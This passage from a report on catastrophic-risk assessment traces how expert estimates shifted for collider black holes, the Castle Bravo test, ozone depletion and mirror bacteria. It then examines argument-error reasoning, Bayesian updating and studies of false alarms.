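The Brookhaven panel had called it "a pipe dream" that any accelerator in the foreseeable future could bring quantum gravity near the strength needed for a black hole. In 2001, Dimopoulos and Landsberg calculated in *Black Holes at the LHC* that CERN's next machine, the Large Hadron Collider, might make a black hole about every second.

Physicists were working with a theory, first proposed in 1998, in which space has extra dimensions too small to notice. Gravity seems weak because it spreads into these dimensions, while light and matter do not. At very short distances, gravity would be far stronger than Newton's constant implies. If it became strong at about one TeV (a trillion electronvolts), two quarks colliding in the LHC could form a black hole. Johnson notes in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that advances in string theory undermined the assumptions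 behind Wilczek's original reply. His conclusion about RHIC still held, because its quarks and gluons collide with at most about 0.2 TeV, but his argument for it could not rule out black holes at the LHC.

Physicists now relied on *Hawking radiation*. Stephen Hawking had calculated in the 1970s that black holes give off particles and lose mass, so one made at the LHC should disappear within about $10^{-27}$ seconds. Nobody has observed this radiation. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, admitted that Hawking's original derivation used apparently invalid assumptions, though several independent derivations reach the same result. They also gave a more general reason to expect decay. In quantum mechanics, an object made from two quarks can turn back into ordinary particles unless a conservation law forbids it, and no such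 law prevents a black hole from decaying.

Most physicists would have considered the arguments for evaporation sufficient, but a few theorists had suggested in print that small black holes might not evaporate. For their analysis, Giddings and Mangano therefore assumed that all these arguments were wrong and asked what a stable black hole would do.

Cosmic rays would have made such black holes too, but these would move much faster than the LHC's. The Earth would still slow and stop one with an electric charge, so the Earth's survival is evidence that charged black holes are harmless. A neutral one would fly straight through. The dangerous case is therefore a stable, neutral black hole. That combination is odd because black holes formed from quarks usually start with a charge, and they would lose it through much the same quantum process that makes them evaporate.

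How fast a trapped black hole grows depends on the size of the extra dimensions. While it is smaller than they are, its gravity is strong and it absorbs matter quickly. Once it outgrows them, it has only ordinary gravity, which is extremely weak for such a small object. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole.

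| Dimensions of spacetime | Earliest serious harm to the Earth | Longest a dense star could last |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Soon, on a geological scale | White dwarf: a few thousand years |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | White dwarf: a few thousand years |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | White dwarf: about 80 million years |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | Neutron star: about 10 million years |

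The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable long before 100 billion years have passed. In the five- and six-dimensional cases, where the Earth would be in danger, white dwarfs could not have reached the ages of a billion years or more that astronomers observe.

In some theories the extra dimensions are also warped, which changes the distance beyond which gravity behaves normally. Giddings and Mangano found that if this distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole could not seriously harm the Earth within the lifetime of the solar system. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes should already have destroyed the white dwarfs that astronomers observe. These ranges overlap, so no theory of this kind is both dangerous to the Earth and consistent with the survival of those white dwarfs.

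The white dwarf argument limits the risk much better than the one from the Moon. It accounts for the difference in speed between natural and artificial black holes, and it allows for the unfavourable case in which cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei, which make fewer black holes. It also avoids the selection effect, because we would still be here to notice if black holes had destroyed distant white dwarfs.

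### CERN's review

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues built CERN's official safety case on this work in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008). They calculated that more than $3\times10^{22}$ cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes.

They could also reassess strangelets using eight years of results from RHIC. The particles from its collisions matched those expected from matter at 1.6 trillion degrees, which is hot enough to melt a strangelet. Strangelets also need a surplus of matter over antimatter, and this surplus becomes less dense as the collision energy rises, so the LHC should be even less likely to make them than RHIC. Collisions between copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, behaved like those between gold nuclei. That supported the panel's decision in 1999 to treat iron on the Moon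 as a fair substitute for gold.

The review was weaker on vacuum decay. Ellis and colleagues argued from "the continued existence of the Universe", an inference that Tegmark and Bostrom had criticized three years earlier. The review also wasn't independent. Four of its five authors worked at CERN, and it relied on a paper by one of them, Mangano. Kent had asked for debates that included experts with no stake in the experiment. Its authors published the white dwarf calculation in enough detail for others to check, so it doesn't depend on their impartiality, but an outside panel would have been more convincing to the public.

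In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the LHC. The judge dismissed the case that September for lack of jurisdiction, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint the same year. None of these courts held a trial on the physics.

### What the LHC has found

Searches at the LHC have found no black holes. In *A search for microscopic black holes, string balls, and sphalerons* (2026), the collaboration that runs the LHC's CMS detector examined 13 TeV collisions recorded between 2016 and 2018. It looked for the spray of many energetic particles that an evaporating black hole should emit. In theories with large extra dimensions, it excluded black holes lighter than 8.4 to 11.4 TeV, depending on the details of the theory.

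The ATLAS collaboration searched for *quantum black holes*, which would be too light to evaporate through Hawking radiation and would instead break into two particles. *Search for quantum black holes in lepton+jet final states* (2026) used data from 2022 to 2024, after CERN had raised the collision energy to 13.6 TeV. That small increase should make the heaviest of these black holes up to ten times as common. ATLAS found no significant excess of events and excluded quantum black holes with masses up to 9.4 TeV.

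Both teams mainly looked for black holes that decay, so they did not directly test for stable ones, the kind people feared. But a stable black hole needs the same strong gravity as an unstable one, and the searches make it less likely that gravity becomes strong at energies the LHC can reach. Dimopoulos and Landsberg's estimate of one black hole a second assumed that gravity becomes strong near 1 TeV, and at that rate the detectors would have recorded millions of them.

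A more powerful collider would reopen the question for heavier black holes. Cosmic rays already cause collisions at energies above 100 TeV, but they become rarer as their energy rises. Giddings and Mangano did their calculation for black holes of up to 14 TeV, so physicists would have to calculate how many heavier ones cosmic rays should have produced in white dwarfs.

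## Dangers that experts first rated too low

The collider physicists were calm from the start, and experts on atmospheric ignition, recombinant DNA and grey goo grew calmer as they worked. People retell these episodes partly because they make good stories, in which a calculation or an experiment removes a threat to the world. Experts have also rated dangers too low. In 1954 they underestimated both the force and the fallout of a hydrogen bomb test, and in 1984 they underestimated the damage refrigerants and spray cans were doing to the ozone layer. In 2024 a group of scientists concluded that their profession had been too relaxed about bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. These three cases show how a reassuring estimate can fail, but not how often, since they were chosen because experts came to see more danger. Neither the bomb test nor the ozone loss came near to ending civilization.

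### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, on the reef of Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The bomb released 15 megatons. Its designers had predicted 6 to 7, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*.

Its fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. Deuterium fuses most readily with tritium, so the designers planned to make tritium inside the bomb by bombarding the lithium with neutrons. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which turns into helium and tritium (T) when it absorbs a neutron:

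$$n+{}^{6}\mathrm{Li}\;\rightarrow\;{}^{4}\mathrm{He}+\mathrm{T}+4.8\ \mathrm{MeV}$$

The other 60% was lithium-7. The designers expected it to be inert, and slow neutrons do indeed make no tritium from it. But when deuterium fuses with tritium it releases neutrons of 14 MeV, which are fast enough to break lithium-7 apart:

$$n+{}^{7}\mathrm{Li}+2.5\ \mathrm{MeV}\;\rightarrow\;{}^{4}\mathrm{He}+\mathrm{T}+n$$

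This reaction uses some energy, but it supplies extra tritium, and the neutron survives to strike another nucleus. Most of the lithium that the designers had treated as inert was therefore fuel. Sonicbomb, a website about nuclear tests, reports that Carson Mark, the head of theoretical design at Los Alamos, had speculated that Bravo might exceed its predicted yield by as much as 20%. The actual excess was more than 100%. Another bomb in the series, Castle Romeo, reached 11 megatons, three times its predicted yield, which *The Black Hole Case* attributes to the same mistake.

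Fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test spread over 7,000 square miles, and the task force had to evacuate three atolls. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) puts the number of overexposed islanders at about 665. The fallout also irradiated American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

Kunkle and Ristvet, who worked for Los Alamos and the Defense Department, dispute the usual popular explanation that the lithium mistake caused the injuries. They cite a message of 18 February 1954 in which Los Alamos gave the task force an upper limit on the yield, one that was "not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". The actual yield of fifteen megatons was far above the designers' best estimate but within this limit. William Ogle, who commanded the scientists at the site, kept aircraft far enough away for an even larger explosion,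 which may have saved their crews.

Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that a bomb of the predicted size would have contaminated the islands anyway. Castle Union, a 7-megaton test in the same series, made a cloud 45 miles wide within ten minutes, similar to Bravo's. Based on winds measured just before Bravo, the expected line of heaviest fallout was only 45 miles from Rongelap, an inhabited atoll. Both men's employers had an interest in separating the design mistake from the injuries, but the cloud measurements support their argument. The measurements do not show that a smaller bomb would have exposed the islanders to equally high doses.

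The more harmful mistake may have been misjudging how quickly fallout comes down. Planners had been very careful before Mike, the first test of a full-scale hydrogen bomb, in November 1952. They asked oceanographers whether the explosion might set off a tsunami, commissioned a study of whether its dust might cool the Earth, and moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. Mike yielded 10.4 megatons without causing a tsunami or any noticeable change in the weather, and most of its radioactive debris seemed to vanish into the upper atmosphere. Reassured by this result and facing tight budgets, the planners decided that for the 1954 tests "every effort should be made to eliminate the necessity for evacuation" of islanders. The people of Rongelap were therefore still at home when debris from Bravo, one of those tests, came down within hours of the explosion.

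Experts had also misjudged where most of the radioactivity would come from. In *The Hydrogen Bomb*, Bethe (1950) told the public that the main increase in radioactivity over an atomic bomb would come from neutrons striking the bomb's case, the ground and the air. He wrote this before anyone had a workable design. The design that worked surrounded the fusion fuel with uranium. According to Sonicbomb, fission of that uranium supplied 8 of the Mike test's 10.4 megatons, and it left a great deal of radioactive debris. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto cited the Japanese fishermen when it warned about fallout in 1955.

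### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. They react with almost nothing in the lower atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina worked out that CFCs would therefore drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and free their chlorine. The stratosphere also contains most of the world's ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Chlorine destroys it in two steps:

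$$\mathrm{Cl}+\mathrm{O_3}\rightarrow\mathrm{ClO}+\mathrm{O_2}$$

$$\mathrm{ClO}+\mathrm{O}\rightarrow\mathrm{Cl}+\mathrm{O_2}$$

The chlorine atom emerges from the second step unchanged, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

This chemistry held up, but estimates of how much ozone the world would lose went up and down for a decade. In the table, Rowland and Molina's estimate comes from Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), and the official estimates for 1976 and 1979 come from Jacobs's *New assessments of ozone depletion* (1980). The other figures come from *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter by Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues in an international assessment. The last column shows results from one group, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which repeated its calculation as understanding of the chemistry changed.

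| Year | Published estimate of ozone loss | Livermore's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 7–13% over 100 years (Rowland and Molina) | 14% (1975) |
| 1976 | 7.5% (US National Research Council) | 7% (1977) |
| 1979 | 16.5% (US National Research Council) | 19% |
| 1981 | 5–9% (World Meteorological Organization) | 5% |
| 1984 | 2–4% (US National Research Council) | 4% |
| 1985 | 5–9% (international assessment) | 7% |

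Livermore assumed the same CFC emissions every time, so its figures changed only because scientists found new reactions and remeasured old ones. Much depended on hydroxyl, a highly reactive fragment of water. Hydroxyl releases chlorine from hydrochloric acid, which does not harm ozone, so CFCs destroy more ozone when there is more hydroxyl. Hydroxyl also turns nitrogen dioxide, which destroys ozone, into nitric acid. The forecast for a fleet of high-flying aircraft, whose exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, therefore tended to move in the opposite direction to the CFC forecast. It went from a 10% loss of ozone in 1974 to a 4% gain in 1978, and back to a 7% loss in 1981.

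By 1984 the outlook seemed mild. The National Research Council's range for ozone loss was the lowest yet, and some calculations that included rising levels of other gases, such as methane and carbon dioxide, showed total ozone increasing. Modellers had also begun to calculate their uncertainty. A group at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center randomly varied all its model's inputs over 329 runs and got an average loss of 6.2%, give or take 5.5 points. In the 125 runs that agreed with measurements of three gases in the stratosphere, the average was 3.0%, give or take 2.2 points.

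In May 1985 British scientists reported that October ozone over Halley Bay, their Antarctic station, had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. Most official estimates were of the average worldwide loss many decades ahead, so a hole over one continent did not strictly contradict them. A few models that divided the atmosphere by latitude had predicted larger losses towards the poles, but none had predicted a loss this large so soon.

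The models lacked reactions that happen on surfaces. Most of the chlorine in the stratosphere sits in two fairly harmless gases, hydrochloric acid and chlorine nitrate. When they meet in open air they hardly react, but on a solid or liquid surface they quickly form chlorine gas:

$$\mathrm{ClONO_2}+\mathrm{HCl}\rightarrow\mathrm{HNO_3}+\mathrm{Cl_2}$$

In the Antarctic winter, clouds of ice and frozen acid form in the stratosphere, and reactions on their surfaces produce chlorine gas. When the Sun returns in spring, its light splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone.

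Johnston and colleagues had listed this reaction. They noted that it was fast on the walls of laboratory vessels and might also be fast on droplets of sulphuric acid in the stratosphere, but they called such reactions "as yet unproven" and left them out of the calculations for lack of data. They admitted they could not say how much uncertainty this omission added. The Goddard group's narrower range therefore covered only the reactions already in its model. In 1986, two members of the panel, Susan Solomon and Donald Wuebbles, proposed with Rowland and another colleague that the reaction took place on polar clouds. Expeditions to Antarctica soon found the chlorine compounds it should produce.

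The low figures of 1984 were not careless, because scientists normally drop unproven reactions. But dropping them biases a risk estimate downward if most of them would add to the damage. Governments acted before the mechanism was certain. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when the forecasts were changing almost yearly, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 began to limit CFCs worldwide.

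### Mirror life

Experts learned from the Bravo test and the ozone hole that they had rated the first two dangers too low. In the third case, scientists raised their estimate by reasoning about an organism that nobody has made.

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms use right-handed DNA and build their proteins from left-handed amino acids. Chemists can make small mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because they seem to last longer in the body. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed.

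According to *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026), scientists first warned against making mirror organisms in 1992, yet the United States, the European Union and China later funded projects to make them, some as recently as 2019. On 12 December 2024, 38 researchers argued in *Science* that nobody should try to make them. Some of them recall in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they had begun to develop a mirror cell themselves around 2018. Giving up their own project makes their judgment more credible, much as Roy Curtiss's reversal did for his in 1977.

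The signatories' main argument is that living things recognize one another by the shapes of their molecules. Antibodies that bind to ordinary bacteria might not bind to mirror bacteria, and the defences of livestock, crops and wild species might also fail to recognize them. Many antibiotics might not work. Viruses and single-celled predators keep ordinary bacteria in check outdoors, but they might not attack mirror bacteria. The signatories feared untreatable infections and permanent damage to ecosystems. Biologists had concluded in the 1970s that laboratory *E. coli* was safe because it competed so poorly outside the laboratory, but a mirror bacterium might spread even if it grew slowly, because so little would kill it.

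No experiment has tested this reasoning, and the most direct test would require making the organism. The reasoning is still better supported than the case for grey goo, because ordinary bacteria prove that a microscopic replicator can live in soil, water and animals. Stanford (2024), four of whose researchers signed, lists experts in immunology, ecology, evolution, planetary science and biosecurity among the signatories, alongside synthetic biologists. The estimated danger of mirror life rose when synthetic biologists worked with immunologists and ecologists, whereas the infectious disease specialists the NIH consulted in 1977 gave answers that lowered the estimate for recombinant DNA. Outside expertise does not reliably push judgments in one direction, so the higher estimate for mirror life is some evidence that the signatories were responding to the biology.

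The best-known dissenter is Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules. Zhu (2025), in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, called for an effort to reconcile the opposing views. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that Zhu considers mirror organisms far beyond present science, and that he and others think it is too early for a broad moratorium on basic research that might lead to medicines. But he has warned that mirror molecules could themselves be toxic or become pollutants. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, told *Nature* that "we should not panic yet", according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*. Both men work in the field that restrictions would affect.

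Others want limits but not a general ban. John Evans and four colleagues proposed reviewing exploratory research at a series of decision points before it goes further (*How to Safely Study "Mirror Life"*, Issues in Science and Technology, 2025). At a 2026 meeting in Geneva, Gérard Escher of the science-diplomacy foundation GESDA argued for a few clear and narrow red lines (*Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, GESDA, 2026).

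These objections mostly concern how soon anyone could make a mirror organism and which research to restrict. They do not make a case that a mirror bacterium would be safe if it escaped. Even the signatories think the ability to make one is well in the future, and the experts Ireland cites expect the technical obstacles to take another 10 to 30 years to overcome.

Policy has so far relied on funders and voluntary restraint. Several American funders have said they will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life, while Britain's main public funder, UKRI, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In July 2026, Ireland knew of no group actively trying to make a mirror organism. But at the end of 2025, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which grew out of the warning, cautioned that other research might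 accidentally make it possible. In a brief that GESDA dates to 2025 and Ireland to March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high", as quoted by United Nations University. They also thought continued progress could make such an organism cheaper and easier to build.

### When the argument itself is wrong

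Nobody yet knows whether the higher estimate for mirror life is right. In the other two cases, the experts calculated competently but used a model that left out something important. Ord and colleagues use Castle Bravo as an example of argument error.

With $X$ for the catastrophe and $A$ for the claim that a safety report's argument is sound, they write the overall risk as

$$P(X)=P(A)\,P(X\mid A)+P(\neg A)\,P(X\mid\neg A)$$

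where $P(X\mid A)$ is the report's own figure and $\neg A$ means that the argument is flawed. Take a reported risk of one in a billion, one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and one chance in 10,000 of catastrophe if it is. Then

$$P(X)=0.999\times10^{-9}+10^{-3}\times10^{-4}\approx10^{-7}$$

or about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

Ord and colleagues write that an argument can fail through a flaw in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was wrong because nobody then knew that radioactivity warms the planet. The nuclear theory behind the Castle Bravo test was adequate, but the model built from it left out the effect of lithium-7. The ozone forecasts also had an adequate theory and an incomplete model. A calculation error caused NASA to lose a Mars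 probe in 1999, when one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

Evidence on how often arguments fail comes from several fields. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1 to 2% of drug administrations. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Longer arguments are more likely to contain a mistake. The analysis by Dar and colleagues that supported the safety of Brookhaven's collider took around 30 steps, and if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in the analysis would be 0.3%.

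These figures are only a loose guide to safety reports. A physicist with months to check a calculation works under different conditions from a nurse at the end of a shift, and most of the errors in the journal sample were slips of rounding or copying. An error counts towards $P(\neg A)$ only if it undermines the conclusion. The Brookhaven panel's large error about the strength of gravity doesn't count, because it exaggerated the danger. However, retractions miss many serious flaws that nobody notices. One in 1,000 is a defensible guess for a careful argument.

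The weaker input is $P(X\mid\neg A)$, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Critics can fairly object that it is guesswork, and Ord and colleagues largely agree, writing that few people would dispute how little anyone knows about its value for the Large Hadron Collider. The result depends almost entirely on this number, so a reader can get almost any answer by choosing it. In the example above, changing it from one in 10,000 to one in 100 raises the total risk to one in 100,000. Changing it to one in a million lowers the total to two in a billion, only twice the reported figure.

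Ord and colleagues nevertheless think the formula puts the burden of proof in the right place. If society would accept a collider that caused at most 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the second term (the chance that the safety argument is flawed times the chance of disaster if it is) must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw is only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think it is too bold to assume a figure that low without further argument. They also apply the method to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the 10% chance that they are right raises the risk from one in a billion to about one in ten million, using their own more pessimistic figures.

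The reply is correct but incomplete, because a flaw in a safety argument does not create a danger. A bridge may have plenty of steel even if the proof that it will stand contains a mistake. Anyone estimating $P(X\mid\neg A)$ should ask how wrong the argument would have to be, and what else would have to be true, for people to come to harm. The Trinity bomb, for example, could not have ignited the air even if the nuclear physics had been wrong by a factor of a hundred. A second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions helps in the same way. Giddings and Mangano's white dwarf argument did this for colliders, because it does not depend on black holes evaporating. The planners of Castle Bravo had a safety margin for the explosion, since they had kept the aircraft far enough away for a yield above 15 megatons, but they had none for the fallout.

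## What drove the revisions

Opinion on these eight dangers changed at very different speeds, and for reasons that deserve very different weight.

| Case | Direction of change | Years until opinion settled | Main cause | Who did the work | Before or after the risk was run | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the atmosphere | Down | Under 1 for most of the theorists, 4 to a full written analysis | Calculation | The bomb project's own physicists | Before Trinity; written up and measured afterwards | Nothing that matters for real bombs |
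| Recombinant DNA | Down | 6 for epidemics from K12, 8 for tumour viruses | Measurement, then safe experience | Molecular biologists and specialists in infection | Mostly after, under containment | Robust strains with dangerous genes |
| Nuclear winter | Down in the 1980s, up from 2007, disputed since 2018 | Not settled after 44 | Calculation | Atmospheric scientists and weapons laboratories | After: large arsenals existed long before 1982 | Soot from a burning modern city |
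| Grey goo | Down for accidents | 18 | Change of design | Drexler and other nanotechnologists | Before: no such machine exists | Whether anyone could build one |
| Colliders | Verdict steady, argument replaced | 9 | Calculation, checked against old stars | Physicists and a few critics | Partly after RHIC started; before the LHC did | Black holes heavier than 14 TeV |
| Castle Bravo | Up | Under a day | The explosion itself | The test's own scientists | After | How much fallout a smaller bomb would have left on the islands |
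| Ozone loss | Down and up, then sharply up | About 13 | Measurement | Atmospheric chemists | After: CFCs had been in use for decades | How far the loss would have gone without controls |
| Mirror life | Up | Not settled | Reasoning across several fields | Synthetic biologists, ecologists, immunologists | Before | Almost everything |

### How far each cause should move an observer

How far evidence should change someone's mind depends on how likely that evidence would have been if the danger were real. Let $D$ mean that the danger is real, and let $E$ stand for the evidence. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a credence, the odds change like this:

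$$\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(\neg D\mid E)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(\neg D)}\times\frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(E\mid \neg D)}$$

Suppose a virologist thinks there is a 10% chance that gut bacteria can spread a tumour virus, or odds of 1 to 9. She runs an experiment that would miss a real danger only one time in 20 and never gives a false alarm. If no animal falls ill, her odds drop to 1 to 180. If she instead has only an assurance from an official with a budget to protect, who would have given it nine times in ten even if the danger were real, her odds drop only to 1 to 10.

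Experts revised their judgments about atmospheric ignition and colliders mainly because of better calculations. A better calculation can justify a very large revision if its margin is much bigger than any plausible error in the inputs. One way to check this is to work out how wrong the least certain input would have to be for the conclusion to fail. The conclusion that the Trinity bomb would not ignite the air passed this check easily, but the claim that no bomb of any size could do so passed only narrowly until Oak Ridge measured the missing number. Calculations of nuclear winter have moved opinion both ways since 1983 because nobody has measured how much soot a burning city would send into the stratosphere, and a more elaborate climate model doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

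A new measurement matters most when it tests the weakest step of the argument. The nitrogen collisions at Oak Ridge, the mice that Rowe and Martin exposed to polyoma, and the ozone readings over Antarctica each tested such a step. The nitrogen and polyoma results lowered the estimated risk, while the ozone readings raised it.

Natural experiments can reach a scale that no laboratory can, but researchers have to show that the natural case resembles the feared one. Giddings and Mangano did this for white dwarfs and black holes. Smoke from oil wells and forests only partly resembles smoke from a city and is easy to overinterpret. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* cites the Kuwait fires of 1991 and the Canadian fires of 2017 as evidence that nuclear winter models "have not held up well to empirical verification", but omits that the Canadian smoke also lofted itself much as the models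 predicted.

Years without an accident are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the easiest to overrate, because they cover only what people have already done. Ruling out a mechanism for catastrophe, as physicists did for ignition of the atmosphere, also covers cases nobody has tried.

A lack of accidents can also hide a faulty precaution. For *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study meant to inform people preparing for risks from AI, Grace (2015) interviewed the Harvard geneticist George Church about the weakened *E. coli* of the 1970s. Biologists had disabled the bacteria by removing a gene needed to make a nutrient. Church and his colleagues had reason to retest this method because they had developed a rival one and suspected the old one was flawed. They found that when ordinary *E. coli* break open nearby, their contents keep the disabled bacteria alive. No accident had exposed this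 weakness in almost forty years. Church also mentioned a mousepox virus that researchers altered in the belief that it would become less harmful, but it became more harmful.

The design change that settled the grey goo question should reduce worry about accidents much more than worry about sabotage. New designs can also increase a danger, as when designers worsened fallout by surrounding the fusion fuel with uranium.

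Pressure from money, law or politics affects what experts study and what they will say in public, but it is not evidence about the danger. It can push experts towards caution as well as reassurance. Grace reports that scientists at Asilomar were pushed towards strict rules by the fear of lawsuits and the wish to stop the government from writing its own rules. One working group disagreed with the final recommendations, but the organizers would not publish its view at length beside theirs. Krimsky suspected that they wanted to avoid a damaging impression of disagreement. By Berg's account, the prospect of commercial products later ended the interest in banning the research. When experts change their public position under pressure, an observer should revise her own estimate of the danger only if they have also learned something new.

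### Do estimates fall with study?

Experts lowered their estimates of the danger from atmospheric ignition, recombinant DNA and grey goo, and raised them for fallout, ozone loss and mirror life. We can't tell from these six cases whether estimates generally fall, because of how the cases were selected. The first three became famous because somebody raised an alarm, so their estimates started high, and this report includes the other three because their estimates rose.

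Most alarms should fade even if experts are right to raise them. Someone who gives a danger a one in ten chance of being real should expect to find that it isn't real nine times in ten. Berg told Grace that the members of his 1974 committee believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that nobody could say the risk was zero. He said this four decades later, when it was more comfortable to remember it that way. But if he remembered correctly, the later evidence confirmed the committee's best guess.

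The same reasoning limits what anyone can infer from a run of false alarms. If four independent warnings each have a one-in-ten chance of being right, all four will turn out wrong about two times in three. Four false alarms are therefore only slight evidence that such warnings should be given less than a one-in-ten chance. A forecaster who knew that further study always lowers the estimate should lower it before doing the study.

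### Insiders and outsiders

Insiders raised most of these alarms, and often the same people helped resolve them. Teller did both for atmospheric ignition, Berg for recombinant DNA and Drexler for grey goo. The main exceptions are nuclear winter, which came from atmospheric chemists rather than weapon designers, and the public scare about RHIC, which began with Wagner's letter.

So insiders are not always too reassuring, but they do seem to become so about work they have committed themselves to. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists thought their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Those scientists may simply have known their own work better, but Robert Pollack, who had called Berg in 1971 to object, admitted that he would probably have rationalized his worries away if they had affected his own research.

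Brookhaven's panel, too, began work when the collider was nearly finished. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* contrasts this with the US government's treatment of private companies, where regulators often intervene over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. The Department of Energy was free to judge its own experiment, and by 2016 it had upgraded the collider and extended the programme without a new safety assessment. Everything learned since supports the physicists' conclusion that the collider was safe, but they overstated how well they had proved it.

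Kent puts part of the blame on ordinary scientific habits. Researchers often dismiss a hypothesis with at best a 1% chance of being correct because it isn't worth their time. But when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "alarmingly high". Kent wanted someone assigned to argue against the safety case. Such a critic might have helped the ozone modellers, who left out unproven surface reactions.

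Outsiders were too alarmed when they lacked expertise in the step of the argument that the danger depended on, as with Dudley on the atmosphere igniting, Wagner on black holes and Joy on assemblers. Among outsiders who knew that step better than the insiders, specialists in infectious disease lowered the estimated risk of recombinant DNA, while ecologists and immunologists helped to raise it for mirror life. Others, such as Bridgman and Kent, did their best work by testing the case for safety, without claiming that the danger was large.

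### Studies of false alarms

Eight hand-picked cases are too few to show how often warnings prove false. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner (2013) examined 88 alarms about health and the environment that other writers had called false. They accepted an alarm as false only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the activity did not pose that risk.

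Hansen and Tickner classed four of the 88 cases as false alarms. In these, American officials urged farmers to plant extra corn in 1971 in case a blight returned, began a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, put a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin in 1977, and were slow to allow the irradiation of food. Of the other 84 cases, Hansen and Tickner classed 28 as real risks, including ozone loss, and 32 as undecided. In another 11, no regulator had acted. In seven, the critics had considered only part of the risk, and in six, the issue was really a trade-off between two risks.

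Critics of regulation had offered many of these cases as examples of overreaction, so it is striking that only four held up. But four in 88 doesn't measure how often warnings prove false, because many of the undecided cases may yet turn out to be harmless. Hansen and Tickner also exclude one of the 11 unregulated alarms, the claim that a childhood vaccine causes autism, because no government restricted the vaccine. Large studies have refuted that claim. Excluding it makes sense in a study of regulators, but a count of how often alarming claims are wrong should include it.

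Cox, in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), criticized the original version of the study, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). He objected that it labelled many uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for instance by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Such criteria would hide any false alarms. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

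Allan Mazur of Syracuse University found far more false alarms than Hansen and Tickner did. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in Resources of his book of the same name, reports that he re-examined 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 and judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not. Some of the difference comes from how cases were classified. Hansen and Tickner took several of their cases from Mazur, including mercury in fish, which they reclassified as a real risk.

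Mazur also looked for signs people could have used at the time to judge which warnings to believe. Warnings were more often true when they came from normal research at a recognized scientific institution than when officials or campaigners raised them. Heavily publicized warnings were no more or less likely to be true. This rule works for ozone but would have misled people about recombinant DNA, where leading molecular biologists raised the alarm, although they were reporting a worry and not a research finding.

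Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases include none of the five main questions. Most concern chemicals, drugs and foods whose effects researchers can study in people or animals. By their definition, ignition, grey goo and colliders would be unregulated alarms, and nuclear winter would be undecided. Recombinant DNA comes closest to their definition of a false alarm, because the NIH made containment a condition of its grants and ordinary K12 work proved not to risk the feared epidemics.

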